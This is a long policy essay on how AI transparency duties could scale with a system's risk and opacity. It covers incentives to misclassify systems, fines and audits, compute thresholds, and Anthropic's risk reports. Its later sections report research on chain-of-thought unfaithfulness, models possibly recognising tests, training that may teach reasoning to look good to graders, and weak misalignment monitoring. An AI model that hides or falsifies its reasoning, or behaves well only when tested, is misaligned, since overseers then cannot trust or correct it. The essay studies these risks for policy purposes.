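| Rule | Debt formula | Film recommender | Sepsis alert | Staff rota | Sepsis alert with risk understated as 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk only | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
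| Sum | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Product | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 8 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Risk, plus 1 if opacity is 3 or more and risk is at least 2 (limit 4) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Under a risk-only rule, the company drops two tiers by writing one optimistic paragraph. Under the maximum, it gains nothing, because the opacity score keeps the alert at 4. The sum and the product fall between these two, and whether the company reaches a lighter tier depends on where the regulator draws the lines. The one-step rule limits the gain to a single tier.

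Using the higher of the two scores looks attractive here because a company would have to understate both to benefit. Opacity is also somewhat easier for an outsider to check, at least when the claim is about the software itself and not what its users understand. But this rule puts the film recommender in the top tier. The recommender's paperwork protects hardly anyone, and a regulator has to read it before getting to the debt formulas.

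Taking the maximum also protects against understated risk only when the system is opaque. If the welfare agency understates its debt formula's risk as 2, the opacity score of 1 doesn't raise the tier, and the formula stays in tier 2, as it would under a risk-only rule. Robodebt's Cabinet paper was misleading about a system anyone could have understood, so the maximum would not have helped in the one well-documented case of a hidden risk.

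### Letting opacity choose the evidence

All these formulas combine risk and opacity into one number. A rule could instead treat them separately, using risk to decide how much evidence an owner must provide and opacity to decide what kind. Parts of this approach already exist in SR 26-2's alternative checks and Singapore's compensatory testing. ASIFMA asked for something similar when it suggested that monitoring a model's outputs may sometimes be an appropriate way to meet explainability expectations.

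| | People can follow the model | People can't follow the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | Staff rota: the spreadsheet itself | Film recommender: a short description and basic results |
| High risk | Debt formula: the full rule, worked cases, its legal basis and data on errors and appeals | Sepsis alert: tests on new patients, false alarms by patient group, results from actual use and a comparison with the best readable model |

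For the debt formula, the most useful disclosure is a worked case. The agency would have to show what the formula does to a casual worker who earned A$26,000 in half a year, and readers would see the false debt. A report on the formula's average accuracy could have hidden it. For the sepsis alert, the ratio of false to true alarms is more useful, because a ward can plan for 1.4 false alarms for each true one, while a doctor would learn almost nothing about a model with 86 inputs from one worked case.

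The main attraction of this rule is that providers gain less by misdescribing how opaque their systems are. A provider that calls its neural network "easy to follow" stays in the high-risk row but moves to the column where it must hand over a rule that people can follow and that reproduces the product's outputs. If it has no such rule, its claim fails when it tries to comply. Providers still have some incentive to misdescribe their systems, since a trial in hospitals costs much more than a copy of a points table. A company might offer a simplified table that matches its model in 90% of cases and hope that nobody tests the other 10%, so the transparency rule should require an exact match.

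Under the two-part rule, a company that understates the sepsis alert's risk as 2 can still supply much less evidence than it should, just as it can under a risk-only rule. It would have to supply the right kind of evidence, but perhaps only one small test instead of results from several hospitals. Using the maximum of risk and opacity closes that gap, but it overburdens the film recommender, a problem the two-part rule avoids. Outside audits and penalties for false classification can reduce the understating of risk, but someone first has to notice that a system is misclassified.

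### The same minimum for everyone

One way to help people notice is to require a short disclosure for every system, whatever its tier. A provider then can't avoid disclosing the basic facts by understating what its product does, because no tier is exempt.

The US rule on health-record software sets such a minimum. It requires 31 items of information about each predictive tool, called source attributes, including the tool's purpose, uses the developer warns against, the training data, how the developer tested the tool and checked it for fairness, measures of performance and plans for updates. The rule has two weaknesses. The list is the same for a model that predicts sepsis and one that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, and there is no standard of accuracy, so each hospital decides from the figures whether the tool is good enough.

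The rule treats all tools that learn from data alike, so no one has to argue about how risky each one is. But 31 items is a lot for the appointment model, whose worst ordinary error is an empty slot or a crowded waiting room, and may be too few for the sepsis model. Makers of harmless tools will resent having to meet the same list, with some justification.

The health IT office's proposal to drop the list would save work on the appointment model, but it would also lose the figures on the sepsis model. Requiring a shorter list for every tool, and the remaining items only for tools that affect diagnosis or treatment, would have kept most of the benefit and addressed much of the complaint.

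ASIFMA makes a related point about inventories of AI in banks, warning that a full register of every use would be an immense burden and could deter firms from adopting AI at all. It still accepted that the register should hold a minimal set of facts about low-risk uses, which is a useful concession from a group that opposed much of the rest.

A workable minimum could be about six lines long:

- what the system is for and who uses it
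- what happens to a person when it produces a given output
- roughly how many people it affects in a year
- how it reaches its output, in one sentence, or a statement that nobody can say in one sentence
- how often it is wrong, if the owner has measured this
- where an affected person can object

An owner who knows the system can supply these facts easily, and writing them down should take about as long as completing an entry in the EU database. If the owner can't supply them, it is useful to find that out before launch.

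The third and fourth lines would have been enough to reveal the problem with Robodebt. A welfare lawyer who read "averages yearly income over 26 fortnights; about 20,000 letters a week" would see both what was wrong and how many people it would hurt. For the sepsis alert, the second line would show that a rapid-response team acts on the alarm, which is hard to reconcile with a risk score of 2. An outsider could make that comparison without seeing any confidential files.

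The minimum still needs a boundary, because an organisation may have thousands of spreadsheets. It should apply to systems that affect decisions about people, rather than to particular techniques such as machine learning. The film recommender could then be left out. The staff rota would be covered, but complying would take little work, because its six lines could be posted on the wall beside the rota.

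## Making a false classification unprofitable

Publishing six lines about every system would help outsiders notice a false classification. For it to be unprofitable, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must also exceed the amount it saves.

### When understating pays

Let *s* be the money that the lighter tier saves, *p* the probability that an authority catches the firm, and *F* the fine. An honest firm spends *s*. A firm that understates spends nothing if nobody notices. If an authority catches it, it pays the fine and then has to comply anyway, at a total cost of *s* + *F*. Its expected cost is therefore *p*(*s* + *F*), and understating pays when

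*p* < *s* / (*s* + *F*)

Suppose the lighter tier saves €200,000, a little less than the first-year cost that Renda and colleagues estimated for one product at a 50-person company. The maximum fine under the AI Act depends on the company's size.

| Company | Maximum fine | Understating pays if the chance of being caught is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small firm, €5 million turnover | €150,000 | 57% |
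| Mid-cap, €100 million turnover | €3 million | 6% |
| Same turnover, too many employees for a mid-cap | €15 million | 1.3% |

These maximums come from Article 99, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces as amended in 2026. For breaches of a provider's main duties, the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which cut the maximum fine for the company in the second row from €15 million to €3 million. EDRi notes that the size limits for mid-caps may rise to 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover, which would make more companies eligible for the lower limit.

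The lower limit is justified because, without it, a firm with €5 million in turnover could face a fine of three times its annual sales. But the fixed costs of compliance are heaviest for small firms relative to their size, so the limit leaves the weakest deterrent for the companies with the most to gain from understating a system's classification.

Most fines will probably be below the maximum, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider factors such as the harm done and the firm's cooperation and size. That would make the real thresholds higher than those in the table.

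### Proving that it was deliberate

A firm that wrongly claims the exemption in Article 6(3) may not be fined. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority that finds such a system to be high-risk must first require the provider to comply. The provider is fined if it doesn't comply in time, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. Article 80 doesn't specify which of Article 99's fines applies, but the 3% limit is the natural reading because a provider that ignores the high-risk requirements has breached its main duties.

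A firm that understated on purpose therefore pays only the compliance costs it should have paid at the start, unless someone can prove its intent. If authorities can prove intent in one case out of four, the expected fine falls by three quarters, and the threshold rises to 21% for the mid-cap and 84% for the small firm.

This leniency is right for honest mistakes, and the vague conditions in Article 6(3) will cause many of them. But it also lets a well-written internal assessment protect a dishonest firm almost as well as an honest one. Authorities can also fine a firm up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to their questions, and the wording doesn't mention intent. For the small firm, however, that fine is at most €50,000.

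### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a caught firm loses everything it saved, but some costs recur every year. Renda and colleagues estimate that maintaining a quality management system costs €71,400 a year. A firm caught after three years would have avoided about €214,000 in maintenance costs, which is more than the small firm's maximum fine. Article 99 lets authorities take such gains into account when setting a fine, but the fine still can't exceed the maximum.

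Customers can make understating a tool's risk more or less attractive. If a reclassified hiring tool loses ten customers who each paid €20,000 a year, the firm loses another €200,000 a year. But customers also save work when a tool is exempt. A hospital, for example, doesn't have to assess an exempt tool's effect on fundamental rights. Some buyers may prefer the exempt product and ask little about why it is exempt.

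Liability matters more for a sepsis alert than for a hiring tool, because the EU's product liability rules cover injuries but not discrimination. The effect on reputation depends partly on who investigates. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, the AI Office, which supervises a limited group of systems, must publish its decisions with the company's name and any penalty. Article 99 requires member states to report their fines to the Commission once a year, which will do much less to make companies worry about losing sales. The AI Office can also recover the full cost of investigating a breach from the company.

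Some firms make no calculation because they honestly think their system belongs in the lighter tier. Larger fines won't correct their mistake, and may push cautious firms with harmless products into the heavier tier. Clear guidance and quick answers from an authority would help more.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

The best evidence on how companies act when their own risk estimates set their regulatory burden comes from banking, since the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital, which banks find expensive. Since 2007, the international agreement Basel II has let large banks estimate those risks with their own models.

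Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's gradual introduction of this system. The 45 banks that chose it moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For a few years, a company could have loans from two of these banks when only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate of the company's risk. Both banks were estimating the probability that the company would default within a year.

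Banks' estimates of default rates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower for loans whose capital requirement depended on the estimates. This reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Losses on those loans were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew how risky the loans were. If actual default rates had been used instead, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

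Understating was worst at banks that were short of capital or did much of their business in lending. It was also worse under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. It was less severe for the very few borrowers with an outside credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare that rating with the bank's own figure.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system, and the underestimation was worse for loans issued after the reform than for those issued just before it. A model can become too optimistic through many small choices, each of which its designers can defend.

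In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared risk estimates from 15 large banks in the US for loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. The difference was as much as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's weight in the capital calculation by a third. The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, so some banks always being optimistic can't explain it. It was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less.

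Some of the variation between banks is honest. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, finds that lenders' estimates for the same loan also differ because they disagree about credit models. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence against any one bank, even if low estimates are suspiciously common among banks that need them.

Trading losses allow a quicker check. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100, so every bank should average about 0.63 breaches (days with a larger loss) a quarter, however risky its trading. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly observations from large banks in the US, Canada and Europe. The average was 0.54 breaches, but when a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter.

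Regulators count these breaches over a year. The first four carry no extra charge, but a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Banks just over this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues explain that a bank over the threshold has already paid much of the penalty, so understating its risk further costs it less. Banks with five breaches may also have worse models than banks with four, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

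### How much of this applies to AI providers

The effect on AI documentation would probably be in the same direction as in these results, but not of the same size. The German banks avoided an average of about €770 million in capital each. If capital cost them 5 percentage points a year more than other funding, this would save each bank about €39 million a year, compared with the hiring firm's €200,000.

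Banks also gain from every small reduction in estimated risk, while an AI provider gains only if it reaches a lighter tier. The owner of a film recommender has no reason to understate its risk. A firm whose product is far above the boundary between tiers would have to understate the risk so much that its own marketing would contradict the claim. Most understating should therefore occur near the boundary, where honest disagreement is also most common.

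Banks face much stronger checks than AI providers do. Supervisors approve their models in advance and inspect them afterwards, and defaults eventually show whether the estimates were right. A hiring tool's mistakes leave no such record, because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. If banks understated risk despite these checks, AI providers near a classification boundary will probably do so too.

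An AI authority with few inspectors could use the pattern of who understated most to decide where to look first, starting with firms that are short of money, depend on one borderline product, and sell something that outsiders can't easily examine. The disputes in the medical device cases were also about borderline products whose class depended heavily on wording.

### Seven remedies and what they cost

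A regulator can make understating risk less profitable by catching it more often, reducing what it saves the firm, or raising the fine. The table compares seven ways to do the first two and shows whether each also works when a firm falsely claims its system is easy to understand.

| Remedy | Effect on understating | Main cost | Use for opacity claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavier tier by default | No saving until the firm proves its case | Delay for harmless products | Good, if proof means rules that reproduce the outputs |
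| Prior notice to an authority | More detection, if officials read the notices | Staff and queues | Good for simple software, poor for users' understanding |
| Random audits | More detection | Skilled auditors | Good, though testing users costs more |
| Public reasons for an exemption | More detection by outsiders | Very little | Good if the firm also publishes the model |
| Classification by observed use | Wording matters less | Records from customers, and a delay | Useful only with tests of real users |
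| Complaints | More detection, if people know about the system | A working complaints office | Good for explanations people can't follow |
| Smaller steps between tiers | Less saved by a small understatement | More boundaries to dispute | Limited, because opacity has no agreed unit |

#### Who decides, and when

A real default would keep a listed system in the heavier tier until someone other than the provider accepted the argument for exempting it. If the authority were too busy to read the file, the protections would stay in place, whereas under a notice procedure like the one Parliament proposed in 2023, the exemption would take effect.

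However, the default is expensive for honest firms. The maker of the PDF converter would have to write the documents required for a high-risk system or wait in a queue behind a hundred other converters. The default makes most sense for claims that an official can check quickly, such as a claim that a product is a 12-line points table.

The German banks show that prior approval is not enough. Supervisors examined every model before it could be used to set capital requirements, and a shortage of staff delayed some approvals. The approved models still underestimated defaults. Officials see how a model performs when they approve it, but the bank still has an incentive to choose optimistic assumptions afterwards.

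#### Random audits

Intensive audits can find what approval missed. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed the internal models of 65 banks in 200 on-site investigations, the largest project its banking supervisors had ever carried out. The ECB (2021) reports that this raised the risk-weighted value of the assets covered by those models by 12%, or about €275 billion. In its project report, the ECB counts over 5,800 findings and attributes some to unclear rules or to different national readings of them, so not all of the problems were attempts to save capital.

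AI authorities can't afford inspections like that for every exempt system, but they can deter false claims by making an inspection likely enough. Suppose an exemption lasts five years, an audit detects 80% of false claims, and the authority always imposes the maximum fine. To make understating unprofitable, the authority would have to audit about one in 60 of the mid-caps' systems each year, but one in five of the small firms' systems. At €10,000 per audit, this would cost about €160,000 a year per 1,000 mid-cap systems and €2 million per 1,000 small-firm systems.

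Even the larger sum is only €2,000 a year for each exempt system. It might still be hard to get from a finance ministry, and the number of qualified auditors may be a tighter limit than the budget. Random selection would also show how common misclassification is, which inspectors can't learn by following up only suspicious cases.

The Act seems to allow this, though not very clearly. Article 80 requires "sufficient reason" to doubt a classification before a formal evaluation, but it also lets authorities make appropriate checks using the EU database. A random first check could provide the reason for a formal evaluation.

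#### Tips from outsiders

The cheapest remedy is to require providers to publish their reasons for claiming an exemption, which the EU dropped from its register entries in 2026. Published reasons can't replace audits, because most outsiders never see how customers use the system, but competitors and former employees who read them can send tips that help auditors choose cases.

Complaints can cost a firm money only if people make them, and a false exemption makes that less likely. If the provider has wrongly exempted a hiring tool, employers may not realise that they have to tell applicants about it. Applicants who never learn that the tool ranked them have no reason to complain.

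New York City's hiring law shows how little a complaint system may produce. The city had received no complaints when Cornell University researchers studied the law, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted in 100percentbronx's *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process When Artificial Intelligence Is Used* (2025), the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, and applicants often didn't know that AI was being used.

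The fines are substantial, but they do little when detection is this weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives a maximum of $1,500 per violation per day, or almost $550,000 for a violation that lasts a year. City officials found only one of the 17 or more potential problems that state auditors found at the same companies, a detection rate of 6% at best. Those problems were flaws in audits that employers had posted publicly, which should be easier to find than a false claim that the law doesn't apply.

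#### Checking what customers do

Classifying a system by its observed use removes much of the benefit of careful wording. According to DLA Piper, New York's agency has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, which should reveal more than reading an employer's website. Reports from customers on how often they depart from a system's output would also help, but they take customers' time, and someone has to check that customers report honestly.

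Evidence from observed use also comes too late to protect the first people affected. Nor does checking always prevent false reports. In the trading data, banks understated their risk even though regulators compared every forecast with the actual losses. The penalty came months later, and a bank short of capital needed relief immediately. A startup with six months of cash might also understate its risk, so its first check should come soon after launch.

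#### Smaller steps

Suppose a regulator replaces the single €200,000 step with four steps of €50,000. If the small firm understates by one step and still risks a €150,000 fine, its threshold falls from 57% to 25%. Understating by all four steps still saves €200,000, but a lie that large should be easier to detect.

Evidence from banks is a reason to be careful with this remedy. Basel II replaced a few broad risk categories with a nearly continuous scale, so a bank gained from every small reduction in its risk estimate. Behn and colleagues think simpler rules with less discretion could work better. Sizova finds that after an attempt to measure trading risk more accurately in the US, banks reported lower risk and underreported it more often. A few moderate steps, each based on facts that an outsider can check, would avoid both a steep drop in duties and constant arguments over small differences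 in a score. A minimum disclosure for every system would also reduce the saving from a false classification without adding a boundary.

#### Fines that match the saving

Another option is to set the fine as a multiple of what the firm saved. A fine of four times the saving gives every company a threshold of 20%, whatever its turnover. The small firm's fine would be €800,000, or 16% of a year's sales. Many startups could not pay that, and a fine that bankrupts a company deters no more than a smaller fine that would also bankrupt it. Small firms therefore need more frequent audits, even though each firm may affect fewer people.

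The fine should also be lower for firms that correct themselves. Begley and colleagues cite the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who showed that offenders may report themselves if the certain penalty for doing so is small enough compared with the risk of a larger one. Under Article 99, self-reporting is already a factor in setting fines. A clearer rule would waive the fine for a provider that moves its system to the right tier before an authority contacts it, so that an honest firm could fix a mistake without having to argue for leniency.

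## General-purpose models, where stakes and opacity rise together

A general-purpose model can rank job applicants, suggest a diagnosis and write software, often for customers its developer has never met. Most of the tiers described so far depend on how a system is used, and such a model has no single use. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a product's marketing indicates its purposes. This works for finished systems but doesn't settle what the developer of the underlying model should be required to do. Lawmakers have therefore chosen measurable proxies for stakes, mainly the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue.

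Risk and opacity are also harder to separate in general-purpose models than in the four example systems. Models trained to be useful for more serious work are usually larger, and their answers are usually harder to check, because someone who can't solve a problem often can't tell whether the model has solved it.

### Thresholds in computing power and money

Caputo (2025) explains why regulators like to measure computing power. Training the largest models takes scarce chips and energy, so officials can track who is doing it. They can also predict roughly how capable a model will be from the resources used to train it, and focus on the big companies best able to bear the burden of regulation.

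The main thresholds count the arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 operations, for models that generate text, speech, images or video | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | Model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
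| California's SB 53, frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, and safety incident reports within 15 days |
| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same compute and revenue thresholds as for California's large developers | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |

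A common approximation puts training compute at six operations for each of the model's parameters on each fragment of text, or token, that it learns from. About two of the six produce a prediction, and the other four work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

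This is more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but about a third of California's. The same developer could stay below the EU threshold by training on 4 trillion tokens, which would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The model would probably be weaker, so in this case the law would be working as intended.

Efficiency gains are a bigger problem. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter, a developer can match the 3.6 × 10^25 model with 9 × 10^24 operations. The new model can do as much harm as the old one but falls below the EU threshold of 10^25. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

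A company can also build on someone else's model, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines it generally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. And a developer can let a model work longer on each question, which uses compute that none of these thresholds counts.

Revenue, like the EU's size limits for smaller firms, reflects what a company can afford rather than what its model can do. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving its model to a subsidiary. But a well-funded laboratory with no products could train the strongest model in the world without having to produce a safety framework in California or New York.

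Developers can't lower these numbers with careful wording, which is an advantage over classifying systems by intended purpose. The EU also handles disputes better for these models than for hiring tools. A developer whose model passes 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the heavier duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

### What the documents tell a reader

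The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with these duties includes a Model Documentation Form, where developers record a model's size, design, release date, training process, data sources, compute and energy use. They give some of this information to companies building on the model and the rest to authorities on request. For models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, developers following the code also send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that describes the evaluations and justifies the release.

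Like the test figures for the sepsis alert, these documents can't show why the model gave a particular answer, and they contain little about how well the developer understands it. The code mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning only as one example of an emerging safety measure.

Public disclosure is patchy even on simpler matters. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their data sources. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they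 do about those risks. The article concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

Part of the fall from 58 to 40 probably comes from changes in the index, since the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Participation, which gives companies an easy chance to raise their scores, also fell. In 2024, every company submitted a report and, on average, disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. For the 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that submitted reports and six, including Anthropic and xAI, whose reports the researchers wrote themselves.

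Who a company sells to also seems to affect how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that the four companies that sell only to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources used to build a model. Business customers can refuse to buy without such information, which gives them leverage that users of a free chatbot mostly lack.

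The index mostly measures how much companies keep secret, so a company could score 100 and still not know why its model gave a particular answer. The risk reports that some developers now publish come closer to addressing that question, because they have to argue that the model won't cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that nobody intended.

### METR's review of Anthropic

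Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an argument works. The company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It then lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, hidden capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

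In a review for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

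A low risk rating that depends on limited capabilities lasts only until a more capable model arrives. After that, the developer needs evidence that it can understand or control the model, which is the evidence METR found lacking. A transparency duty based only on current risk would therefore require this evidence too late. Anthropic's rating has already changed since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the comparable risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible".

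The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Still, a developer with a worse report might have used the veto, so a law that requires outside review should forbid developers from vetoing publication.

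### Reporting how much of the reasoning people can read

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives regulators an unusual opportunity, because people can read these steps but not the model's parameters. A transparency requirement that scales with opacity could make developers disclose how much of this reasoning is in plain language and how reliably it reflects what the model does. As either declined, developers would have to undergo more outside testing.

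The reliability of a model's written reasoning needs to be tested. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint pointing to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The method gives a figure that an outsider can reproduce, although both models are now long out of date and a hint about a quiz question is less serious than a plan to sabotage a project.

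Suppose a developer replaces one model with another and reports the following invented results.

| Disclosure | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks on which all the visible reasoning is in plain language | 95% | 70% |
| Cases in which the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer | 80% | 50% |
| Planted rule violations that a reviewer catches by reading the reasoning | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
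| Outside testing owed | Two weeks | Six weeks, with access to internal logs |

The third row is the most useful for safety because it measures whether reading the reasoning helps someone catch a problem. The earlier experiments on ordinary models showed that people can understand an explanation and still miss an error. The first row is the weakest, since a model can write clear sentences that have little to do with its answer.

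Researchers have proposed most of the disclosure part. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and about 40 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy it. Neither this recommendation nor any law in the table above sets a fixed amount of extra testing for a given decline in how well people can monitor a model's reasoning.

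Developers have a reason to hide a decline if reporting it means more work. Suppose a false figure saves a developer $10 million in testing and delay. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By the same calculation as for the hiring firm, the developer can expect to profit from the false figure unless the chance of being caught is above 91%. The law also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer could say that it chose an easier test.

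Sometimes the developer may not know about the decline. If training rewards a model partly for what its reasoning says, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, whether or not it is accurate. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the grading. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic failed to do this in about 8% of training episodes for its Claude Mythos Preview model, and that this was at least the second such incident. Whatever the size of the effect on the model's reasoning, a reader would need to know about the error to interpret any reliability score, so the duty should cover how the developer trained the model as well as the test results.

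Another objection is that competition could discourage companies from keeping their models' reasoning readable. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out in 2025 that models may come to work better or more cheaply without readable reasoning. A company that kept its models' reasoning readable would then fall behind, so the practice might survive only if companies or governments agreed on it. Extra testing for less readable models would offset part of the advantage of those models, but only in countries that required it.

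Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish raw reasoning, because competitors can use it to train their own models. A regulator can avoid this problem by sending the raw text to evaluators and publishing only the scores.

The hardest objection is that the science isn't ready. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it's hard to tell whether it is safer or has only learned to do well on the benchmark. A fixed legal threshold for readable reasoning could have the same problem within a year.

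Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. That seems the better place to start. A law could require developers to disclose the test design, results and a sample of the reasoning now, and set the thresholds once several developers have reported in the same way. It should also require some outside testing for every model above the compute threshold, so that developers gain less by hiding a decline.

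The testing has precedents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the companies chose to take part, and the developer with the most to hide would presumably decline.

### Capability as a third scale

A rule could also scale duties with a model's capabilities, regardless of how people use it or how well they understand it. Some companies' voluntary policies already work this way. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that can automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found in November that the July models had plausibly crossed it, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic sets this threshold itself and revised it before the August report. A company that can revise its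 own threshold can end up choosing its own tier of duties, even if it acts in good faith.

OpenAI wants the leading companies to share a measure. On November 30, 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

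Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. Pachocki (2026) had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Researchers show a model text it has not seen before and record the probability it gives to each actual next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options.

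The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for model loss on private company code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The proposal therefore combines two scales, since capability determines when a developer owes more evidence and that evidence has to concern opacity.

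Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

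OpenAI's curve supports the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A disclosure rule based on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as about equally capable. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

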